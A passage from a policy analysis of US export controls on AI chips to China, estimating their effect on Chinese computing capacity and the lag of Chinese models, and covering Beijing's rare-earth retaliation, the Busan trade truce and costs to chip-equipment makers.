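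The table shows how much computing capacity China would have had at the end of 2025 with different shares of Nvidia's output, assuming that Chinese companies had made as many chips as they did and nobody had smuggled any. It also relies on the assumption that Nvidia made 12 million of the 20 million H100e in the world at that time. This is reasonable because Google's own chips account for almost 4 million, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei for most of the rest.

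| China's share of Nvidia's compute | Nvidia chips in China | All AI chips in China | Actual total (2.0 million) compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 million | 3.9 million | 48% lower |
| 20% | 2.4 million | 3.3 million | 39% lower |
| 15% | 1.8 million | 2.7 million | 26% lower |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 2.1 million | 5% lower |

The controls left China with between 5% and almost 50% less computing power at home than it would otherwise have had. Where the figure falls in that range depends almost entirely on whether China would have kept its share while American companies were buying chips at an unprecedented rate.

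It also depends on the assumption about Huawei. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought any Nvidia chip they wanted and would probably have bought fewer Huawei chips, so China's total would have been lower than the table shows.

Rentals reduce the loss further. With rentals included, Chinese companies had access to about 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is between the totals for a 15% and a 20% share. If either share is realistic, smuggling and renting had made up for most of the capacity lost to the controls, although Chinese companies might have rented some chips abroad in any case. They also paid more for smuggled chips and had less control over rented ones. Because rentals offset part of the loss, the November 2026 rule on them could matter more than some of the earlier restrictions on sales.

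### The American spending boom

The EU is a rough comparison for China because it had a similar slowdown without similar controls. Its supercomputing capacity grew sevenfold between October 2022 and July 2025, slightly less than China's. Over the same period, the Federal Reserve data show that imports of servers, processors and related parts rose 1.8-fold in the EU, 1.9-fold in China and Hong Kong, and 3.5-fold in the United States. These categories include ordinary computers, but export controls are unlikely to explain all of China's relative decline, because Europe's was just as steep.

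Europe is an imperfect comparison because it has no companies like ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, which had the money and the users to justify far larger chip purchases. Without the controls, China's computing capacity would almost certainly have grown faster than Europe's, so comparing the two gives a rough minimum for the controls' effect.

The timing is also ambiguous. Banyan Hill reports that the United States received 60–63% of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The first two rounds of controls therefore did little to change the American share of new supply. The share rose when Washington stopped sales of the H20, but American spending on data centres was also rising sharply that year.

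Monthly imports are clearer evidence that the H20 restriction had an effect. Imports into China and Hong Kong doubled from February to March 2025, the month before the restriction. Between March and July they fell by half, while American imports rose by a third.

Controls may also have added to the American total. CNAS (2026) finds that the supply of AI chips has become the main limit on how fast companies can build data centres. When Nvidia cannot meet demand, a chip that does not go to China goes to another customer, often an American one. A chip that goes to an American buyer instead of a Chinese one widens the gap by adding to US capacity as well as limiting China's.

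### Weaker investment in China

Chinese companies also spend much less. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, or 12% of the combined total. If chips had gone to the two countries in proportion to this spending, China would be near the bottom of the counterfactual table, and the controls would have made little difference to how many chips it has.

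Spending partly depends on what a company is allowed to buy. Alibaba cannot budget for Blackwell chips that nobody is allowed to sell to it, and the money it spends renting chips in Malaysia does not count as investment. Chinese spending was also growing by more than 80% a year, slightly faster than American spending, so companies were willing to build.

It therefore seems most reasonable to guess that China would have bought 15–20% of Nvidia's output without the controls, a share between what current spending implies and what China used to buy. If so, the controls had reduced computing power inside China by roughly a quarter to two-fifths by the end of 2025. No direct measurement supports this range, and it does not cover 2026, when Beijing became a larger obstacle.

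### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Washington was responsible for almost all the restrictions on China's supply until July 2025, when it allowed H20 sales again. After that, Beijing rather than Washington discouraged purchases. If Chinese companies had kept buying H20s at their earlier pace, they would have added about 70,000 H100e by the end of the year, or 3% of the total in China. Beijing's policy therefore explains very little of the gap at that date.

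The Institute for Progress estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow exports to China of up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could produce itself that year. Washington had approved 880,000 chips by May, but only tens of thousands arrived. The full 880,000 would have increased China's end-of-2025 computing capacity by more than 40%. McGuire had warned that sales of three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028, but Beijing did not want even a third of that number.

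However, Beijing was partly reacting to the controls. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Beijing would have had less reason to give up foreign chips if it had never lost access to them. The controls may therefore have indirectly caused some of the 2026 shortfall, even where Washington was willing to allow sales.

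### Paper ratings and usable performance

Figures in H100 equivalents (H100e) make China's capacity look larger than it is for training. By peak processing rate, Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e and Nvidia's H20 as 0.15, yet ChinaTalk judges the 910C slightly worse than the H20 for training. If so, the 650,000 910Cs in China should count as about 100,000 H100e instead of 500,000, and China's total falls from 2.0 million to 1.6 million.

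Software is one reason for this lost performance. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expect Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Better software may recover some of that performance without new chips.

The ratings can understate China's capacity to answer users' requests, because they don't count the fast memory of its H20s. This advantage shrinks as newer systems reach other countries. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as processing power, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while processing power alone grew 2.6-fold. Chinese companies can obtain most of the systems behind that growth only by renting or smuggling them.

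## What less computing capacity has meant for Chinese AI models

The best Chinese models perform about as well as American models released several months earlier. A shortage of compute should produce such a delay, and a simple calculation gives its approximate length.

### From a deficit to a delay

Suppose an American laboratory has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, and its compute grows fivefold each year. It had a fifth of its present compute one year ago and a twenty-fifth two years ago. At some point between those dates it had a tenth, which is what the Chinese laboratory has now. In general:

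delay in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

With a ratio of 10 and a growth factor of 5, the delay is 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

That answer assumes that training a model of a given quality always takes the same amount of compute, but it takes less each year because developers find better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year while compute grows fivefold, the combined growth is fifteenfold a year and the delay falls to about 10 months. This shorter delay also assumes that the Chinese laboratory gets the better algorithms as soon as the American one does.

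The growth rates are estimates, and the estimated delay is sensitive to them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Epoch AI figures from early 2025 that compute grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined 13.8-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, without better algorithms, a tenfold compute deficit means a delay of 20 months.

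Because the formula uses logarithms, even a large change in the deficit changes the delay only a little. Doubling the deficit adds about three months at fifteenfold growth and five at fivefold. The controls had probably reduced computing power inside China by a quarter to two-fifths by the end of 2025, which would have added one to two months at the faster rate and two to four at the slower one. Most of the calculated delay would have existed without the controls, because American companies spend much more.

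### National totals and single laboratories

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but no laboratory uses all of its country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommender systems, smaller companies' models and other services. OpenAI alone used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, nearly as much compute as all the chips in China provide.

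Epoch AI's figures for individual laboratories do not include Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Institute for Progress comparison in which the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even after counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The institute estimates that this alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The formula gives almost the same answer with a growth factor of 13.8.

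### What tests of the models have found

Evaluators usually look for an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one, then count the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields. The cyber results below come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and a later finding listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

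| Evaluator and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models and the American frontier, general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber tasks | "Significantly below" the frontier, no figure in months |
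| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's test of DeepSeek is the most informative of these because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. CAISI used a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, that means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times DeepSeek's. On a set of tasks where DeepSeek would solve half, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93%.

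The measured gap depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's model appeared only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself had reported. It tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics competition, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On these tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the Chinese models had gained ground. It warns that its results apply only to cyber skills and do not predict whether open models will soon match the large improvements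 American models made in April 2026.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. These were preliminary results on a few benchmarks, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

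Other tests made Kimi K3 look like the leader. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) emphasised its first place in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), in which people compare results and vote for the one they prefer. But The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the problems in a very hard mathematics benchmark, where some American models solved close to 90%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

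Some media reports express the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% for June, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Such figures depend heavily on how difficult the test is. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek was 0% behind GPT-5.5 in that mathematics competition and 44% behind on PortBench.

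By late November the gap looked wider again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the change came from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but only if American companies stop Chinese companies from learning from American models.

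Measuring the gap in months can also be misleading. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open models, most of which are Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of only four months, but by 8 points in score. American models normally take about seven months to improve that much, since Epoch AI puts their pace at 14 points a year. Because the best models improve in jumps, a Chinese model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

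### Why the lag is shorter than the calculation

One possible reason is that China concentrates its chips in a few laboratories. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had that many. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek later had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. Together these have the computing power of about 28,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, or 14 times as much computing power, so the formula predicts a delay of about a year.

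DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, did much better than that. On Epoch AI's index it scored between OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, and o1, released one month earlier. DeepSeek's large stock of chips cannot explain such a short lag. Concentrating chips in a few laboratories does not help the leading Chinese ones as a group either, because their 16-to-1 deficit is larger than the national deficit.

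Greater efficiency is another possible explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took about an eighth as much compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, eight months of ordinary progress would cut the compute needed by about half, leaving a roughly fourfold difference unexplained.

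DeepSeek's engineering was also good. CSIS reports that American researchers reproduced some of its results and that American companies were adapting its techniques. This reduces DeepSeek's advantage, since a published improvement helps everyone. ChinaTalk adds that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and should therefore find more improvements. The fifteenfold growth rate is already based on the assumption that both sides have equally good algorithms. Efficiency makes the lag shorter than ten months only if Chinese laboratories have methods that American ones lack.

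Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. The Institute for Progress estimates that this cuts the 13-month delay by about 6.5 months. Under the formula, halving the delay is equivalent to reducing the deficit from 16-fold to its square root, fourfold, so distillation has about the same effect as having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes the same comparison, but it uses the institute's figures, so it is not separate evidence.

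Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following the leaders is more than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies can also copy proven techniques and buy specialised training data cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price for it.

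Distillation is probably the most important reason for the short lag, although there is little evidence on how much it contributes. Anthropic's new defences may soon test this explanation. The company says early evidence suggests they have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If the defences keep working and distillation matters as much as the institute thinks, the lag should grow. The lag may grow least in programming, because a customer can still see the actions a model takes and check whether the resulting code runs.

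Rented chips make Chinese laboratories stronger than China's domestic computing capacity would suggest. But the 16-to-1 ratio already includes those chips, so they explain less than one might expect.

The measured lag may understate how far Chinese models trail American ones. Benchmarks can miss differences, as the DeepSeek results show, and release dates hide some of the American lead. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds about two months to the usual seven-month estimate.

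### Experiments, users and revenue

The final training run of a model takes only a small part of a laboratory's compute. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million H800 hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1. If it had 10,000 H800s, that was about 3% of their capacity for a year. Developers use far more compute to test ideas beforehand and to serve users afterwards. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between serving users and research, which includes training. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

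A laboratory short of chips can therefore protect its main training run by cutting back elsewhere. Chinese developers have described something like this. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Both men had an interest in getting more chips, but neither gained much by admitting weakness in public.

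A lack of experiments could have a delayed effect, since today's experiments lead to later models. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that it also makes recruitment harder, because researchers at Chinese laboratories have less freedom to try new ideas. She gives other reasons, including pay about an eighth of the American level, so it is hard to tell how much the chip shortage contributes.

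Limited computing capacity can affect even the best Chinese models. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

A Chinese company can charge low prices and still lack the chips to serve many users. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, a full run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. Chinese companies also publish most of their best models for free, so customers can run them on their own chips or pay another provider to run them. This brings Chinese models to many more users than Chinese data centres could support, though their developers earn little from it.

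Chinese AI companies trail their American rivals by much more in revenue than in the capability of their models. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It estimates the two American companies' annualised revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, so the Chinese total would be around $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level in about April 2025, based on the growth in Epoch AI's figures. The six Chinese companies were therefore about 16 months behind in revenue, more than twice the usual estimate for their models.

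The chip shortage is only one cause of the tenfold gap in revenue. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. The difference in users is large but much less than tenfold, so Chinese companies must also earn less from each user. They would probably earn less per user even with plenty of chips, because they charge low prices and offer free models.

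Whatever its cause, low revenue makes the shortage harder to overcome. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as the six Chinese companies earned from AI in a year. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for chips with profits from their other businesses, but start-ups such as Zhipu and Moonshot depend much more on investors.

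## China's countermeasures and the costs to the supplier countries

China cannot yet make most of what the controls block, so Beijing has retaliated mainly by restricting exports of raw materials that other countries find hard to replace. It has also put pressure on foreign companies, reserved part of its own market for domestic chips and paid for the development of Chinese chipmaking machines.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

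China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, shortly after Japan's equipment controls took effect. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China's commerce ministry stopped approving exports to the United States of both metals, antimony, and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the chip controls. The ban did little direct harm to AI processors, which are mostly silicon. Gallium and germanium matter more for radar, power electronics and fibre-optic networks.

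Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, polishing compounds and coatings. The ores are fairly common, but refining them is difficult, and China has about 70% of the world's refining capacity, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the rare earths needed for chipmaking at about 90%, but its share of all the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers at only a little over 5%. That low overall share is not very reassuring, since a missing coating can stop a factory as easily as a missing machine, even if the coating is cheap.

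In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, this time in response to President Trump's tariffs. Licensing lets officials decide how much each buyer gets without announcing a ban. Yttrium, one of the seven, protects turbine blades and the inner walls of etching machines. UA.News, a Ukrainian site citing OilPrice, reports that China's exports of yttrium oxide have fallen to about two-fifths of their 2023–24 average. Japan received 4 tonnes in September 2026, compared with 51 a year earlier. China was also in dispute with Japan over Taiwan, so Japan's chip controls may not be the reason for the drop.

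These restrictions are barely visible in total rare earth exports. China exported 62,585 tonnes in 2025, 12.9% more than the year before and the most since 2014, according to customs figures cited by SunSirs (2026), a commodity-data company. Most of that tonnage is more common rare earths, whereas the April licences cover scarcer ones that buyers need in small amounts.

### Pressure on companies and allied governments

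In May 2023 Chinese regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory from the American manufacturer Micron. In October 2025 Beijing added TechInsights to its list of unreliable entities. The Canadian firm had found a TSMC die inside a Huawei processor.

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that often cost only a few cents each, did more damage. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the US Entity List. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. Within days Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips, and carmakers on several continents warned that they might have to halt production. As Amuse on X notes, the trade resumed as part of China's deal with Washington that autumn, and the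 Dutch then suspended their order.

Beijing has made a vaguer threat over the MATCH Act. In *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) recalls that the commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in April 2026 if the bill became law. The ministry did not say what they would be. Beijing also courts the Dutch. On 25 November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers reaffirmed their talks on export controls in a declaration, a day before the Dutch trade minister told parliament that he opposed the bill.

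### The affiliates rule and the controls of October 2025

Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often get around its restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50%. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that listed owners' stakes are added together, so one with 30% and another with 20% would be enough. Control alone does not count, so a firm would stay outside the rule even if a listed company held 49% of it and appointed its whole board.

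An affiliate is subject to the strictest restrictions that apply to any of its owners, including those under the foreign direct product rule, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. A Huawei subsidiary would therefore have trouble buying advanced chips from Taiwan as well as from the United States.

BIS expected the rule to lead to only 245 licence applications a year, according to the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025). The effect on trade was potentially much larger, because suppliers had to find out who owned each customer and could turn away doubtful ones. Applied Materials estimated that the rule would cost it about $600 million in sales in its 2026 financial year, or roughly 2% of revenue.

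On 9 October China issued six announcements of its own. *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group, reports that four required licences for synthetic diamond, rare-earth processing equipment, five more rare earths, and lithium batteries and their materials. A fifth restricted the technology for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets, and barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign projects without permission.

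In the remaining announcement, China claimed authority over goods made outside its borders, much as the US does. Bloomberg Government's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) describes controls on products with "even traces" of certain rare earths. The threshold was 0.1% of the product's value, compared with the ordinary US threshold of 25% for sales to China. A German company selling a $5 million machine to South Korea could have needed Beijing's permission because of $5,000 worth of Chinese material. Beijing said it would normally refuse permission for military uses.

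These announcements came only ten days after the affiliates rule. Beijing had probably prepared such detailed controls earlier and chose this moment to use them.

Trump responded by threatening an additional tariff of 100%. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. Washington shelved the tariff and suspended the affiliates rule, which had been in force for six weeks. China suspended the October controls for every country, as UDN's *中國暫停實施6項稀土出口管制措施* points out, so companies in Europe and Japan benefited too. It also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and promised general licences for American users and their suppliers, which National Law Review expected to remove some controls dating from 2023.

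The first Chinese end dates in the table come from two notices by the commerce ministry, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) and MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025).

| Measure | Start | First suspension ends | Extended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's six announcements | 9 October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
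| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 3 December 2024 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | No suspension | None |

### When the first year ran out

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 24 September 2026 that the truce would continue for two more months. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS postponed the affiliates rule on 9 November without changing it. China extended its own suspensions the same day. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* describes the extension as part of the negotiations over a lasting trade deal. The affiliates rule will return automatically in January unless BIS acts again.

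The two governments disagree about whether China has kept to the agreement. On 6 November Bessent demanded that China immediately carry out all its Busan commitments, including those on rare earths, according to UDN. The article also cites a think tank's finding that the volume of Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75% in the year after the agreement. This is weak evidence because the article does not name the think tank, though it fits what happened to yttrium.

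The truce has held through at least one new American chip control. BIS's rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, and five days later China still extended the pause on its gallium ban. China's separate ban on exports to the US military remains in force. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods, and China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in December.

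### What each side could obtain

Beijing has shown that it can inflict economic harm on the United States in response to new American controls. Washington gave up the affiliates rule even though BIS had presented it as a way to stop evasion, a purpose unrelated to trade. Earlier, in May 2025, Washington had restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to ease rare-earth exports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also linked the return of H20 sales that July to the supply of magnets.

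China's rare-earth controls have worked most clearly against recent American measures. The older controls on memory and chipmaking machines remain, although Beijing asked for relief on memory. Washington did relax its older chip controls to allow H200 sales, but Beijing then let few of those chips in.

Amuse on X calls the exchange a success for Trump, who gained Chinese concessions by suspending a rule he could easily restore. But China mostly gave up restrictions it had imposed three weeks before Busan. The general licences and the end of the gallium ban would have been a real gain if supplies had returned to normal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Washington as choosing between bargaining with its technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts that it will end up somewhere in between.

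Chinese restrictions work faster than American ones because a factory uses up its stock of a material within months, while it can run the machines it already has for years. They are probably also easier to get around. Yttrium costs about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China, so anyone who can refine it elsewhere has a strong reason to do so. Lynas, an Australian company, plans to start refining it in Malaysia in 2028. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers self-sufficiency unrealistic for the US chip industry but argues that second suppliers, mineral reserves and targeted investment could greatly reduce China's leverage.

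### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

American controls give Chinese companies a similar incentive. Critics point out that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, by Bernstein's estimate.

Much of the policy behind that rise predates the controls. China started a national programme for chipmaking equipment in 2008 and a state chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and set self-sufficiency targets in its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. A second round of the fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019. The third and largest round, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), came in 2024, after the main controls had begun.

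Beijing has also guaranteed sales for domestic products. It has told state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips, which gives Huawei customers who might prefer Nvidia. Heffernan reports that by May 2026 Jensen Huang had said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Such an order can raise the domestic share of equipment purchases even if Chinese machines have not improved.

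The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to try unproven domestic machines, which subsidies alone had not done. Chipmakers normally avoid such machines because a fault can ruin wafers worth far more than the discount on the machine. But if foreign suppliers might have to stop deliveries, buying domestic machines becomes a form of insurance. Domestic toolmakers then gain experience in a working factory, which is what they need most.

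Chinese toolmakers have come closest to foreign quality in etching and deposition, where American firms are strong and American rules are strict. They remain far behind in lithography, where ASML could continue to sell many of its DUV machines. This pattern partly fits the view that the controls were the main cause of this progress, since Chinese firms should then have advanced most in the machines that foreigners could no longer sell freely. But lithography machines are also the hardest to build, so the pattern might look much the same without controls.

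EUV is better evidence against the critics. Chinese companies have been unable to buy an EUV machine since 2019, which gives them as strong an incentive to build their own as a control can create. Seven years later, their prototype is not known to have produced a working chip. Even a less demanding Chinese DUV machine, announced in 2023 for the 28-nanometre generation, has never gone into use, according to Heffernan. Another Chinese immersion machine reached limited production only in 2026.

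The evidence on SMIC is also mixed. ICLE, an American law and economics institute, cites Gregory Allen's finding that SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. The October 2022 controls therefore cannot have caused that advance, although the loss of EUV in 2019 may have. Allen also found that the controls held SMIC to the low tens of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, when it had planned hundreds of thousands. SMIC's capacity has since grown but is still well below those plans.

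The controls have probably sped up Chinese toolmaking, mostly in fields where it was already improving, while limiting what Chinese chip factories could produce in the meantime. People who expect the next few years to decide the AI competition could accept a stronger Chinese equipment industry in 2035 in exchange for those limits, but those who expect a longer competition have more reason to worry about it.

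### Toolmakers' revenue and research

Toolmakers benefited from the first years of controls because Chinese factories stockpiled whatever equipment they could still buy. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. In the first nine months of 2026, China accounted for 19% of ASML's total revenue.

Part of the fall in China's share reflects growth in ASML's sales elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML earned €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines, which Ma describes as more than a quarter of its sales. That implies total sales of perhaps €12 billion, compared with an average of about €7 billion a quarter in 2024, so China could buy as much as before and still account for a much smaller share.

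Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China more than ASML does. China provided about 37% of Applied Materials' revenue and 44% of Tokyo Electron's in their 2024 financial years, so suddenly losing that business would hurt both companies badly.

The industry mainly argues that sales to China pay for the research that keeps foreign machines ahead. ASML spent about €4.3 billion on research and development in 2024, or 15% of its sales. At that proportion, losing a fifth of its sales would cut the research budget by almost €900 million. But ASML made a net profit of €7.6 billion that year, so it could have maintained its research by accepting a lower profit, which smaller and less profitable suppliers are less able to do.

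*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models the same problem for American chip companies in a scenario where they first lose 10% of their Chinese revenue and eventually all of it. The model uses each country's market share in each type of chip and allows competitors from China, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to take over the lost sales. ITIF concludes that lower revenue could reduce research and weaken American firms' position. The modelled policy is much broader than the present one, and the model leaves out the foreign direct product rule, which exists partly to stop foreign firms from taking those sales.

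*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and a colleague, compared American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to US export controls with companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. Many stopped supplying other Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that the suppliers replaced their lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

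The study covers many industries besides chips, and its share-price result measures the losses investors expected. It also largely predates the AI boom, which has since given chip and equipment makers many other buyers.

A wider ban on chipmaking machines would also tighten chip supply for other industries. The Hindustan Times notes that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand production without new DUV machines. Some in Washington might welcome slower Chinese expansion. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that a surplus of such chips could drive other producers out of business and leave the world dependent on China.

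### Which country would suffer more from a supply shock

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to model a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the US and Chinese economies.

These tables show indirect as well as direct dependence. In a hypothetical example, a carmaker uses $2 of chips and $20 of electronic modules for every $100 of cars, and the module maker uses 15 cents of chips for each dollar of modules. The cars then depend on $5 of chips, $2 directly and $3 through the modules. For a whole economy, the standard calculation is:

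x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

Here f is what final buyers want from each industry, A is what each industry needs from the others per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix, and x is the total output each industry must produce, directly and indirectly, to meet final demand.

A confidential study commissioned by the US chip industry in 2022 also found China more vulnerable, though by a smaller margin. It estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut economic output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), citing the New York Times. The margins are hard to compare because one study measures exposure and the other measures lost output.

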